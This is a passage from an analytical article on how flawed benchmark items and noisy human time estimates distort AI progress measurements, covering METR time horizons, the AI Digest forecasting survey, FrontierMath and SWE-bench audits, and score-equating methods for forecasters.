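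A shallower curve predicts lower success on short tasks and higher success on long ones. METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so a strong model has few failures on long tasks to lower the curve there, and the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The published horizons imply that the slope, β, was about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 and rose to at least 0.9 when METR treated the short tasks as passes. The predicted success rate on a 15-minute task rose from 91% to at least 96%.

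These slopes also show why METR does not calculate 99% horizons from the same curve. The formula would give Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of 19 seconds with the original results and about 4 minutes with the altered ones, so the estimate would depend on a handful of failures.

A mistake in METR's program had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the program penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The doubling times METR published in January predate this correction, which would probably lengthen them slightly.

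Several other curves are less sensitive to easy failures. One caps the success rate at 99.5% to allow for a few mistakes or broken tasks. METR's published results imply that this cap lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon only to about 11 hours. Giving every model the same slope lowers it to a little over 8 hours. METR tested the alternatives by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results, and the shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope beats METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, and improved on it by letting difficulty vary freely with time.

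### Errors in the human times

A wrong answer key causes a task to be scored incorrectly, but a task can also have the wrong human time, which puts it at the wrong place on the horizontal axis. If a 4-hour task is recorded as taking 12 hours, a model that passes it gets credit for a 12-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks lack valid measured times and rely on an expert's figure instead. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

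METR measured the spread in its task lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and researchers' estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. The geometric mean of four people's times is more accurate, and should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length in 80% of cases.

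Random errors flatten the curve, because some tasks with short recorded times are really longer and harder. This lowers the 80% horizon of most models. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, so models near the top of the suite get 50% horizons that are too long. As a simple check, METR reduced every recorded time above 8 hours to 8 hours, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%.

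METR also tried SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which adds more errors of the same kind to the recorded times because the unknown errors already in them can't be removed. METR created 200 altered datasets at each level of added noise by multiplying the times by random factors, then recalculated the horizons. It fitted a curve through the results and extended it backwards to estimate what the horizon would have been with no noise.

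For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that doubling the noise had raised the horizon by about 57% on average. In 95% of the individual datasets, the effect fell between no change and a rise of 150%, so METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. With a shared slope, the same correction lowered the horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The estimates with and without a shared slope had differed by several hours before the correction and were 13 minutes apart after it.

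Correcting for noise in the human times made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so the noise would make the recent part of the trend too steep. Taken at face value, the correction to Opus 4.6 lowers its 50% horizon by about two-thirds of a doubling, or roughly three months of progress at the revised rate.

METR's decision to count only successful human attempts biases the horizons in the opposite direction. If the people who gave up on a task would have needed longer than those who finished it, the recorded time is too short and the models' horizons are too low. This matters most for long tasks, where the human success rate was often below 50%. METR left out failed attempts because many had little to do with the task's difficulty. For example, its payment scheme rewarded people for giving up quickly and moving on to another task.

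*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the trend widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts all the horizons together. But if researchers had overestimated only the long tasks, by a factor of two, the newest models' horizons would appear one doubling longer than they are. This would hardly affect the long-run trend, since METR's task lengths span about 13 doublings, but it could create much of an apparent acceleration in the last year or two. ErnestScribbler could not test the related possibility that METR assigned stronger people to harder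 tasks, and asked METR for the data.

### The steeper trend on SWE-bench Verified

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans can change the measured doubling time. For example, in 2025 METR tried to repeat its measurement on SWE-bench Verified, using published results for six models, from GPT-4 to o1, and the reviewers' estimates of how long each problem would take to fix. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

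METR's explanation is that the time estimates were too low for the easiest problems. The reviewers had sorted problems into four time bands, and METR assigned each problem the geometric mean of its band's limits, so a problem in the "under 15 minutes" band counted as 3.9 minutes. METR then timed its own contractors on four random problems from this band. The problems took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. Two problems from the one-to-four-hour band took an average of 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120.

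Underestimating how long only the short problems take humans makes weak models' horizons too low and barely affects those of stronger models, so growth looks faster. The results fit this pattern. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew 6-fold on METR's tasks, from 6.4 to 39 minutes, and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.8 to 51 minutes.

The reviewers' estimates may have been right, because they were for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR's contractors had never seen it. On problems from one of METR's own projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Either kind of time could support a trend if used consistently, but the reviewers' estimates agreed with the contractors' times only on long problems.

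Four problems are too few to replace the estimates. If 33 minutes is typical of the shortest band, its problems take about as long as those in the next band, which METR counted as 30 minutes. More than 90% of the benchmark's problems would then be roughly the same length, leaving little basis for fitting a curve. The faulty tests that OpenAI later found probably don't explain the steep trend, because tests that reject correct work mostly lower the scores of stronger models.

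### Beyond 16 hours

By early 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, whose upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

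On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A model near that limit passes most of the tasks that could show where its ability ends. Its estimated horizon therefore depends on a few long tasks, most of which have no measured human times, and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them.

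*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results that METR released on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a horizon of about one working week for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

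That is about 110 days, compared with the 131 days METR reported in January. The difference could reflect faster progress, but the tasks have changed again and the newer figure may cover a different period. A fair comparison would need the same models' results on the tasks both suites share. Human times are also harder to check for the longer tasks, because timing several people on a week-long task is expensive and the alternative is an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of four.

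## Checking past forecasts against corrected benchmarks

Revisions like METR's change both the scores people extrapolate from and the scores they use to judge old forecasts. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict what AI models would score on five benchmarks a year later. Auditors have since found serious faults in two of those benchmarks.

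### The AI Digest survey

The survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It had 421 respondents after filtering, and all questions were optional. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (AI Futures Project) explains that the combined forecast for each question is the median of the forecasters' own medians, so a few extreme answers have little effect on it.

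Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which reviewed the results, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The respondents as a group were therefore more bullish about AI than most people, but those who expected this after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner.

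| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 points |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 point |

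RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 0 is the code a model starts with and 1 is a strong human solution.

In late December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, with scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. About two-thirds of the forecasters on the final leaderboard answered after that.

### SWE-bench Verified: was 88% out of reach?

In its review, Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores had not come closer to 90%. It doubted that flawed problems were responsible, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5–10% and 87% of the problems had been solved at least once in its own runs. A few weeks later, OpenAI flagged 82 of the 500 problems in an audit.

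The audit is good evidence that the forecasters had mainly misjudged the ceiling. Some had expected the benchmark to saturate at around 90%. With a 90% ceiling, a score of 88% means passing 98% of the sound tasks. With the 83.6% ceiling implied by the audit, passing the same share would give a score of 81.7%, less than a point above the actual record. The two best models at the end of the year came from rival companies and scored 80.9% and 80.0% in R&D World's comparison, as they might if both were close to the same limit.

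The faulty tasks made a score of 88% harder to reach but did not rule it out. Since 87% is more than 83.6%, models must already have passed a few of the flagged tasks at least once. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 93.9% in April 2026, so the forecast of 88% came true a little over three months late.

Nobody has rescored the 2025 models on a corrected SWE-bench Verified. The table shows what the record holder, Claude Opus 4.5, would have scored on the 418 unflagged tasks, depending on how many flagged tasks it passed.

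| Flagged tasks passed | Success on the other 418 | Forecast of 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 9 points too low |
| 31 | 89% | 1 point too low |
| 37 | 88% | correct |
| 60 | 82% | 6 points too high |

If Opus 4.5 passed 31 of the flagged tasks, as GPT-5.2 may have, the 88% forecast was very close to its success rate on the sound tasks.

The starting score could also explain the miss, even if no tasks were faulty. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7% because it was the best of five attempts, and put the single-attempt record in December 2024 at 62%. A forecaster who went from 71.7% to 88% was predicting a gain of 1.06 in log-odds. The same gain from 62% leads to 82.5%, close to the actual result. Some of the forecasters who explained their answers had used the older figure of 55%, but mistakenly starting from 71.7% could account for as much of the miss as the flawed tasks do.

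Forecasters have already drawn lessons from the uncorrected score. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. The research group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow" and puts progress across all the scenario's quantitative predictions at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Correcting one benchmark would probably change that average only a little, because the average also covers revenue, computing power and other measures. But a flattened coding score is weak evidence that coding ability was improving slowly.

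### FrontierMath: an accurate forecast of a faulty score

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of luck. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other when the two groups were pooled, which gave a forecast of 40%.

The 40.7% result corresponds to 118 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. The survey's organizers used Epoch AI's evaluation to settle the question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math* gives nearly the same figure, 40.3%, for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Both scores come from the uncorrected version of the benchmark.

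Epoch AI later added scores on the corrected version for some notable models, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The problem counts also allow a rough estimate for the best model of 2025. If all 118 of its passes were among the 162 to 172 sound problems, it solved 69–73% of them, so its rate on sound problems was at most about 71%. If the 118 passes included a tenth of the flawed problems, that rate drops to 63%. If the model solved 71% of the sound problems but only half of the corrected ones, it would score 62% on the corrected version.

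Comparing the original forecast of 40% with 71% would exaggerate the error, because the same flaws had lowered the record score that forecasters started from. If o3's 24% came only from sound problems, then it had solved about 42% of all the sound ones. One way to adjust a forecast is to apply the log-odds gain it implied to the corrected starting point. For example, a rise from 24% to 50% is a log-odds gain of 1.15, and the same gain from 42% leads to 69%.

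The next table applies this to the AI Digest forecasts and to a smaller set from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked users the same question, and 15 of them had a combined forecast of 65.7% in February 2025. The errors are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Error on the published score (40.7%) | Error on sound problems (71%), forecast unchanged | Error on sound problems, forecast adjusted |
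|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, everyone: 40% | −1 | −31 | −11 |
| AI Digest, after o3: about 50% | +9 | −21 | −1 |
| Metaculus: 65.7% | +25 | −5 | +11 |

The AI Digest forecast was much closer to the published score than the Metaculus forecast. When only the sound problems are counted, the two adjusted forecasts miss by the same amount, one too high and one too low, and the forecasts made on AI Digest after o3's announcement are the most accurate. The adjusted figure for all AI Digest respondents is the least reliable, because many of them had started from 2%. If the model passed some flawed problems, its true rate would be below 71%, and the lower forecasts would be more accurate than they appear here.

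Epoch AI's review may also have drawn the wrong lesson from the published score. In May 2025, its author expected scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and considered 75% a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most of the graduate problems might score close to 75%. After the result was only 40.7%, the review concluded that these levels were a poor guide to what models could solve and that o3 had raised expectations too far. If the true rate on sound problems was near 71%, the original reasoning was much better than it seemed.

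### The Metaculus question on 85%

Another Metaculus question shows forecasters allowing for errors but underestimating them. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew forecasts from 293 people. One factor listed as making this less likely was that the "error rate is probably 10%", the same allowance that Epoch AI used in October 2025.

If 10% of the problems were flawed, a model could reach 85% by solving about 94% of the others, which would be difficult but possible. With the larger share of flawed problems that Epoch AI later found, a model that solved every sound problem would still have needed to pass nearly two-thirds of the flawed ones. No model was likely to do that, because FrontierMath answers are hard to guess.

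The question resolved No, and almost certainly would have however good the models were. Forecasters who gave a low probability were right, but the outcome is poor evidence that they understood the pace of progress. Given the estimate of 71%, the best models of 2025 would probably have fallen short on a corrected benchmark too.

### Changed tasks in the other three benchmarks

The largest forecasting miss was on Cybench, and changes to the benchmark explain little of it. The survey question specified the original 40 tasks from August 2024, in case the makers replaced any. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, notes that the top score came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had rebuilt. Including the 40th task would have given 80% or 82.5%, at least 18 points above the forecast. If some correct solutions were marked wrong,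 the true miss was larger.

An outdated record explains more of the error. The survey gave 35% as the best score so far, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1, which Binksmith and colleagues learned only later. Starting from 45% and keeping the same growth in log-odds raises the forecast to 71% and cuts the error from 20 points to 11. Epoch AI thinks forecasters also paid too little attention to the existing trend and expected companies to avoid reporting high scores in hacking.

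OSWorld's tasks changed during the year, so by December the benchmark was no longer the same as the one in the forecast. Epoch AI quotes Greg Burnham, who points out that a July update altered most of the tasks and that the makers had since rewritten the instructions for another 10%. A further 10% rely on live data from the web.

The effect of these changes is hard to estimate without running an older agent on the new tasks. If 17% of the original tasks had been impossible and the updates had repaired them all, the repairs would account for the whole 13-point miss. Students completed 72.4% of the original tasks, so 17% could have been impossible, but the students could have failed for other reasons. The record of 72.6% doesn't show that AI had matched the students, because the students had worked on the earlier version.

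The OSWorld result also changed after Epoch AI published its review. An edit raised it from 66.3% to 72.6%, which increased the forecast error from about 6 points to 13, although neither the forecast nor the models had changed.

The RE-Bench result of 1.13 came from a run of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks the question covered, so the forecast of 1.1 may be less accurate than it looks. If the model had made no progress on the other two tasks, its average would have been 0.81. If it had reached the highest scores thought possible on two of the tasks with the most room for improvement, its average would have been 1.53. The forecast could therefore have been about 0.3 too high or 0.4 too low. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might also have scored higher.

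### How forecasts resolve after a revision

Specifying the tasks in advance helps only if somebody runs that exact set. The survey specified the tasks for both RE-Bench and Cybench, but both questions still resolved on incomplete sets.

The Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* left its resolution to AI Digest. Its rules allowed for adjusting or disqualifying scores if contamination had substantially raised them, but had no similar provision for wrong answer keys. The published score of 40.7% falls in the market's 40–45% range. The estimated score on the sound problems, 71%, falls in the top range, 65–100%, so a rule requiring corrected scores could have changed who was paid.

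Traders argued about whose score should count. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares the 32% that OpenAI reported for o3-mini using its own set-up with the 11% the model scored using Epoch AI's. One trader argued that a score is meaningful only if every model is tested in the same way. Another replied that a company's set-up is part of the AI system and should count. An earlier version of the market had already resolved above 30% based on OpenAI's figure.

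The announcement of the 2026 survey, which closed on 25 January, doesn't mention revised benchmarks. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath less than five months later. One of Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 shows why a rule about which version counts would be useful. Before the correction, she predicted a score of about 80% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, a little below the 85% implied by her forecast for Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. To score 80% on the original version, a model would need to solve every sound problem and more than half of the flawed ones. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 Pro has already scored 87.7%, which is above both figures. Her forecast is therefore far too high for the original version but too low for the corrected one.

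### Flawed items compared with other causes

Flawed items may have changed the FrontierMath forecast error by about 10 to 30 points, depending on the group of forecasters and whether their starting point is corrected too. On SWE-bench Verified, flawed items could account for nearly all of the 7-point miss or little of it. Other causes had effects of a similar size. The announcement of o3 raised the median FrontierMath forecast by about 40 points within weeks, and the choice of evaluator changed o3-mini's score by 21 points. On Cybench, correcting the starting record still leaves a miss of about 11 points, probably because models improved faster than people expected.

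Forecasters can also be badly wrong about quantities that have no answer key. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the result was $30.4 billion. Some forecasters gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the result. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 77% for FrontierMath.

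Five benchmarks over one year are too few to estimate an average effect, particularly because their scores tend to rise together. But AI Digest has the individual answers, including FrontierMath forecasts from 353 people. Scoring those answers against both the original and corrected versions would show whether the people who seemed best at predicting AI progress understood it better or happened to choose numbers that matched a faulty benchmark.

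## Building a forecast that allows for flawed items

Most forecasters have to make their forecasts before anybody has properly audited the benchmark, as the AI Digest respondents did. They can still allow for flawed items by first specifying the benchmark version and grader, then estimating a range for the share of flawed items, fitting the trend across that range, linking old and new scores if the benchmark changes, and reporting how much of the final uncertainty comes from flawed items.

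### Fixing the version and grader

A forecast should specify the items, answer keys, grader, scaffold, number of attempts and any limits on time or text. Forecasters should also save each model's result on each item if they can get it, because these records make later corrections much easier.

Leaderboards can change without notice. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) detects changes by comparing successive saved copies of a leaderboard. It starts a new version of a benchmark when more than half of the models that appear in both copies have a different score and the median change is at least one percentage point. This rule catches large revisions but can miss small ones. For example, repairing a problem's faulty grader would not trigger the rule if fewer than half of the models had solved that problem.

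### Putting a range on the flawed items

If an audit exists, a forecaster should base the range of error rates on its estimate and interval. Otherwise, the forecaster has to borrow error rates from similar benchmarks, and shouldn't assume that careful review has brought the rate close to zero. Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, received an average of three hours of human review each. For *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well the tests covered each task, then checked the 15 tasks with low ratings. Ten had real problems, two were false alarms, and three needed more expertise to judge. An early range should also extend well above the makers' own estimate, since FrontierMath's rose from 7% to 42%.

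Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, and models A, B, C and D, released three months apart, score 42%, 46%, 50% and 54%. A forecaster wants to know when a model will pass 90% of the sound items. The forecaster corrects the scores for flawed items, assuming that models pass 10% of them and that there are no false passes, then fits a straight line to the log-odds of the corrected scores. The table shows the results for four possible shares of flawed items. Month 0 is the release of model A.

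| Flawed items | Speed in log-odds | Reaches 90% of sound items |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 a year | month 47 |
| 10% | 0.72 a year | month 40 |
| 20% | 0.82 a year | month 32 |
| 30% | 1.01 a year | month 24 |

The forecast moves by almost two years, even though no score is close to a ceiling. A larger share of flawed items means the models are already better than they look and are improving faster.

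### Joining two versions

When a benchmark is revised, the forecaster has old scores for some models and new scores for others. Exam boards have the same problem whenever they write a new set of questions, because a student who gets an easier set would have an unfair advantage. They solve it by equating, which finds the scores on two versions of a test that represent the same level of ability.

The simplest method is to give both versions to the same people. This is awkward with students, who get tired and learn from the first sitting. AI models do neither, so an evaluator can run several models on both versions and compare the results directly. The linear formula in Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, matches scores that are equally far from their averages, measured in standard deviations:

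new = M₂ + (S₂/S₁) · (old − M₁)

M₁ and S₁ are the mean and standard deviation of these models' scores on the old version, and M₂ and S₂ are those for the new version.

Linear equating produces a different line from the regression that a forecaster might fit by habit. Moses (2025) explains in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that regression multiplies the equating slope by the correlation between the two sets of scores. That gives the best prediction of a single score, but it pulls converted scores towards the average. Weak older models would then look better than they were, and progress would look slower. Linear equating is also symmetrical, so the same line converts scores in either direction.

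The unchanged items provide a second link, which exam boards call an anchor. If two groups of students take different versions of an exam, their results on the shared questions show which group is stronger. Similarly, saved results on the unchanged items let forecasters compare AI models even if a company has withdrawn an old model and nobody can rerun it.

### A worked example

The makers of the invented benchmark now correct 100 of its 500 items (20%), and models E and F come out after the revision. The evaluator can't rerun A and B because they have been withdrawn, but reruns C and D on the new version and also runs E on the old one.

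| Model | Month | Old version | New version | Joined series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 42% | | 50% (converted) |
| B | 3 | 46% | | 55% (converted) |
| C | 6 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| D | 9 | 54% | 65% | 65% |
| E | 12 | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| F | 15 | | 75% | 75% |

Models C, D and E have both scores. Their old scores have a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 4, and their new scores have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 5. The formula is therefore

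new = 65 + 1.25 · (old − 54),

which converts A's 42% to 50% and B's 46% to 55%.

The anchor items confirm this. A passed 210 of the 500 old items, and its saved results show that ten of those passes were on items the makers later corrected. It therefore passed 200 of the 400 unchanged items, which is also 50%.

A careless forecaster might instead splice the two series by using the score published at each model's release, the old score for A to D and the new score for E and F. The next table compares the resulting forecasts.

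| Scores used | Speed in log-odds | Reaches 90% | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version only, A to D | 0.64 a year | month 47 | month 61 |
| Spliced without adjustment | 1.18 a year | month 27 | month 35 |
| Joined by equating | 0.87 a year | month 30 | month 41 |

Using only the old version makes progress look too slow and leads to a forecast of 90% on a benchmark where these models could never score above 82%. The unadjusted splice overstates the speed of progress by 35% and puts the 95% date six months too early. It also exaggerates the gain from D to E, where the published scores rise from 54% to 70%, which is three times the real gain in log-odds.

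The error grows if the forecaster looks only at recent models. The published scores of D, E and F give a speed of 1.9 a year, with a model reaching 90% in month 22. Using D's new score instead lowers the speed to about 1.0 and moves the date to month 29. Someone looking for signs of accelerating AI progress could easily mistake the effect of a revision for acceleration. Even METR's long-run trend partly mixes old and new estimates, because the earliest models keep theirs from the old suite.

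### When the linear formula fails

Suppose model E had learned to pass 40 of the 100 flawed items instead of 10. Its old score would be 64%, and its new score would still be 70%. The formula would now convert A's score to 55%, five points too high. This error would be hard to notice from the fit, because all three models used to fit the line would still lie within 1.5 points of it. The anchor items would reveal the error, since A still passed only 50% of them.

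One of Moses's conditions for sound equating is that the conversion should be the same whichever group of test takers is used to estimate it. Testing this for AI models means fitting the line separately for weak and strong models, and for different developers, if there are enough models. A conversion based only on strong models is an extrapolation when applied to weak ones. It can also produce impossible results, such as converting an old score of 85% to 104% in the worked example. A more flexible method matches percentile ranks. According to Kolen, linear equating agrees well with this method in the middle of the range but less well at the extremes.

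The formula works badly on real scores from FrontierMath's Tier 4. When fitted to the four systems with scores on both versions, it converts the 47.9% of Google's AI co-mathematician to 88%, but that system's actual new score was 75.6%. For GPT-5.5, the converted score is nine points too low. Three of the four systems are strong and one is weak, with none in between. Google's system also had extra computing power in the original test, which breaks another of Moses's conditions, that systems take both versions under the same circumstances.

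The two versions must also test the same thing, because equating corrects for differences in difficulty but not in content. If a revision replaces vague requests with precise ones, no formula can recover how the old models would have handled the vague ones.

Anchor items can distort a comparison if they are not typical of the whole test. In an example from Kolen, two groups both average 75% on a test with equal numbers of two types of question, but each group is better at a different type. If three-quarters of the anchor items are of one type, the group that is better at that type appears to be five points ahead. When a benchmark revision mostly corrects hard items, the unchanged items left as the anchor are too easy, so the forecaster should compare models at each level of difficulty.

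Errors also build up when a benchmark goes through many versions and each is linked only to the one before. Linking version 3 to version 1 as well as to version 2 makes it possible to check for this. More elaborate equating methods exist, but no method is best for every case. *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared 69 techniques using data from 1,000 real exams because experts still disagreed about which to use when. When only a handful of models have been tested on both versions, the linear formula and a check against the anchor items are usually as much as the data can support.

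### Reporting how much uncertainty comes from the items

To measure how much uncertainty about the share of flawed items adds to the forecast's variance, the forecaster can run the forecast twice. The first run holds that share at its central value and varies everything else, including sampling noise, the choice of models and the shape of the curve. The second run varies the share as well. The increase in variance from the first run to the second is the amount due to the flawed items.

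In the invented example, suppose that before the revision the forecaster considered 10%, 20% and 30% flawed items equally likely. The three forecast dates, months 40, 32 and 24, have a standard deviation of about 6.7 months. If all other sources of error have a combined standard deviation of 5 months, the total is √(6.7² + 5²), or about 8.3 months, and uncertainty about the share of flawed items accounts for 64% of the variance. This forecaster would gain more from an audit than from another few months of scores. If that uncertainty accounted for only 10% of the variance, an audit would barely narrow the forecast.

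### Composite indices

A composite index joins many benchmarks at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) currently combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. It applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1/(1+e^(−α(C−D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and models that have taken several benchmarks link them, much as C, D and E link the two versions in the worked example. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

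ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. So raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

The fitted curve always rises to 100%. The method's original paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which has the same upper limit. Only Epoch AI's rescaling for known error rates allows for a lower ceiling. The fit treats each rate as exact, so the published 90% intervals exclude uncertainty about the rates.

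An unmeasured ceiling on scores makes strong models look weaker than they are. Suppose a benchmark has ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, but 10% of its items are impossible. A model that passes 95% of the sound items has a capability of about 159, but it scores 85.5% overall, which corresponds to a capability of about 154 if the ceiling is ignored. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that five ECI points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched, so the model would look about one doubling worse if judged on this benchmark alone.

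The model's other scores reduce the error, unless many hard benchmarks have hidden ceilings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random to see how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Its estimates of annual progress ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units on the paper's own scale, around a main estimate of 0.55. This is a useful test for errors in a few benchmarks, but not for a bias most of them share.

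Setting the ceiling too low causes the opposite error. If Epoch AI rescaled SWE-bench Verified to the 83.6% ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit, Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% would become 112%. The program would cut this to 99.9%, the highest value it accepts. With a slope of 0.21, that score would put the model's capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and the model would look almost perfect at coding.

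If a model has scores on both versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only the score from the new version in the index. This avoids counting nearly the same problems twice, but it also discards the most direct comparison between the versions. The old version's estimated difficulty therefore depends on models that were never tested on the new version and on their scores on other benchmarks.

An index can also make the effect of flawed items look like a difference in skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and took this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses on coding. A higher pass rate on the faulty tasks would produce the same result. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, which can represent real specialization better. It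 would still need separate scores on sound and faulty tasks to tell the two explanations apart.

### Wording a forecast question

A forecast question should settle these issues before anyone answers it. The following wording, for an imaginary benchmark and evaluator, specifies the version, how to treat corrections, and a fallback.

> This question resolves to the highest score that the Example Institute publishes by 31 December 2027 for any model on ExampleBench 2.0, using the 500 items, answer keys and grader released on 1 March 2027. The score must cover all 500 items and be the average of at least three runs with one attempt per item. Later corrections to the items, keys or grader do not affect this question. Any scores the Institute publishes on a corrected version will settle a separate companion question. If the Institute stops running version 2.0, the organizers will convert scores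 from its successor by linear equating. They will do so only if at least five models, both weak and strong, have scores on both versions, and if the formula predicts each model's version 2.0 score to within three points when fitted to the other models. Otherwise they will cancel the question.

The companion question lets forecasters separate their view of AI progress from their view of the benchmark's errors. A question about whether a score will pass a threshold also needs a rule that cancels it if an audit finds that the ceiling is below the threshold. That rule would probably have cancelled the Metaculus question about whether a score would pass 85% on FrontierMath.

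Forecast questions about composite indices are harder to define precisely. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores if Epoch AI revises its method or its set of benchmarks. If the meaning of the scores changes, the resolver may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. This covers most situations, but leaves the adjustment to one person's judgement after the result is known. Ordinary updates can also change a model's score without anyone retesting it, because Epoch AI refits the index to all its data. A model just below 165 could rise above it when Epoch AI adds a benchmark the model has never taken.

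Epoch AI may also change the two models that fix the scale. A forecasting question can allow for this by using a ratio, the best model's lead over GPT-5 divided by GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stays the same if Epoch AI shifts or stretches the scale. On the current scale, a score of 170 gives (170 − 150)/(150 − 130), or 1.0. The ratio could still change if the benchmarks change, so the question should also specify a dated release of the index.

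### The case for leaving a benchmark alone

jonathanpgabor suggests treating benchmarks like software, with small corrected releases and reruns only on the tasks that changed. A commenter who maintains benchmarks for a living replied that this underestimates the work. Developers withdraw old models, complex agent tests are slow to run, and frequent changes defeat the purpose of a benchmark, which is to give everyone the same fixed set of tasks. A frozen version contains known errors, but at least they are the same errors for every model.

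This is a good argument against replacing a benchmark every few weeks. It is also a good reason to keep a frozen version while scores are low, since a constant share of items that reject correct work hardly changes the growth rate at that stage. The argument weakens as scores rise. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified stayed the same, but newer models passed many more of the faulty ones, so a ten-point gain in 2026 did not mean the same as one in 2024.

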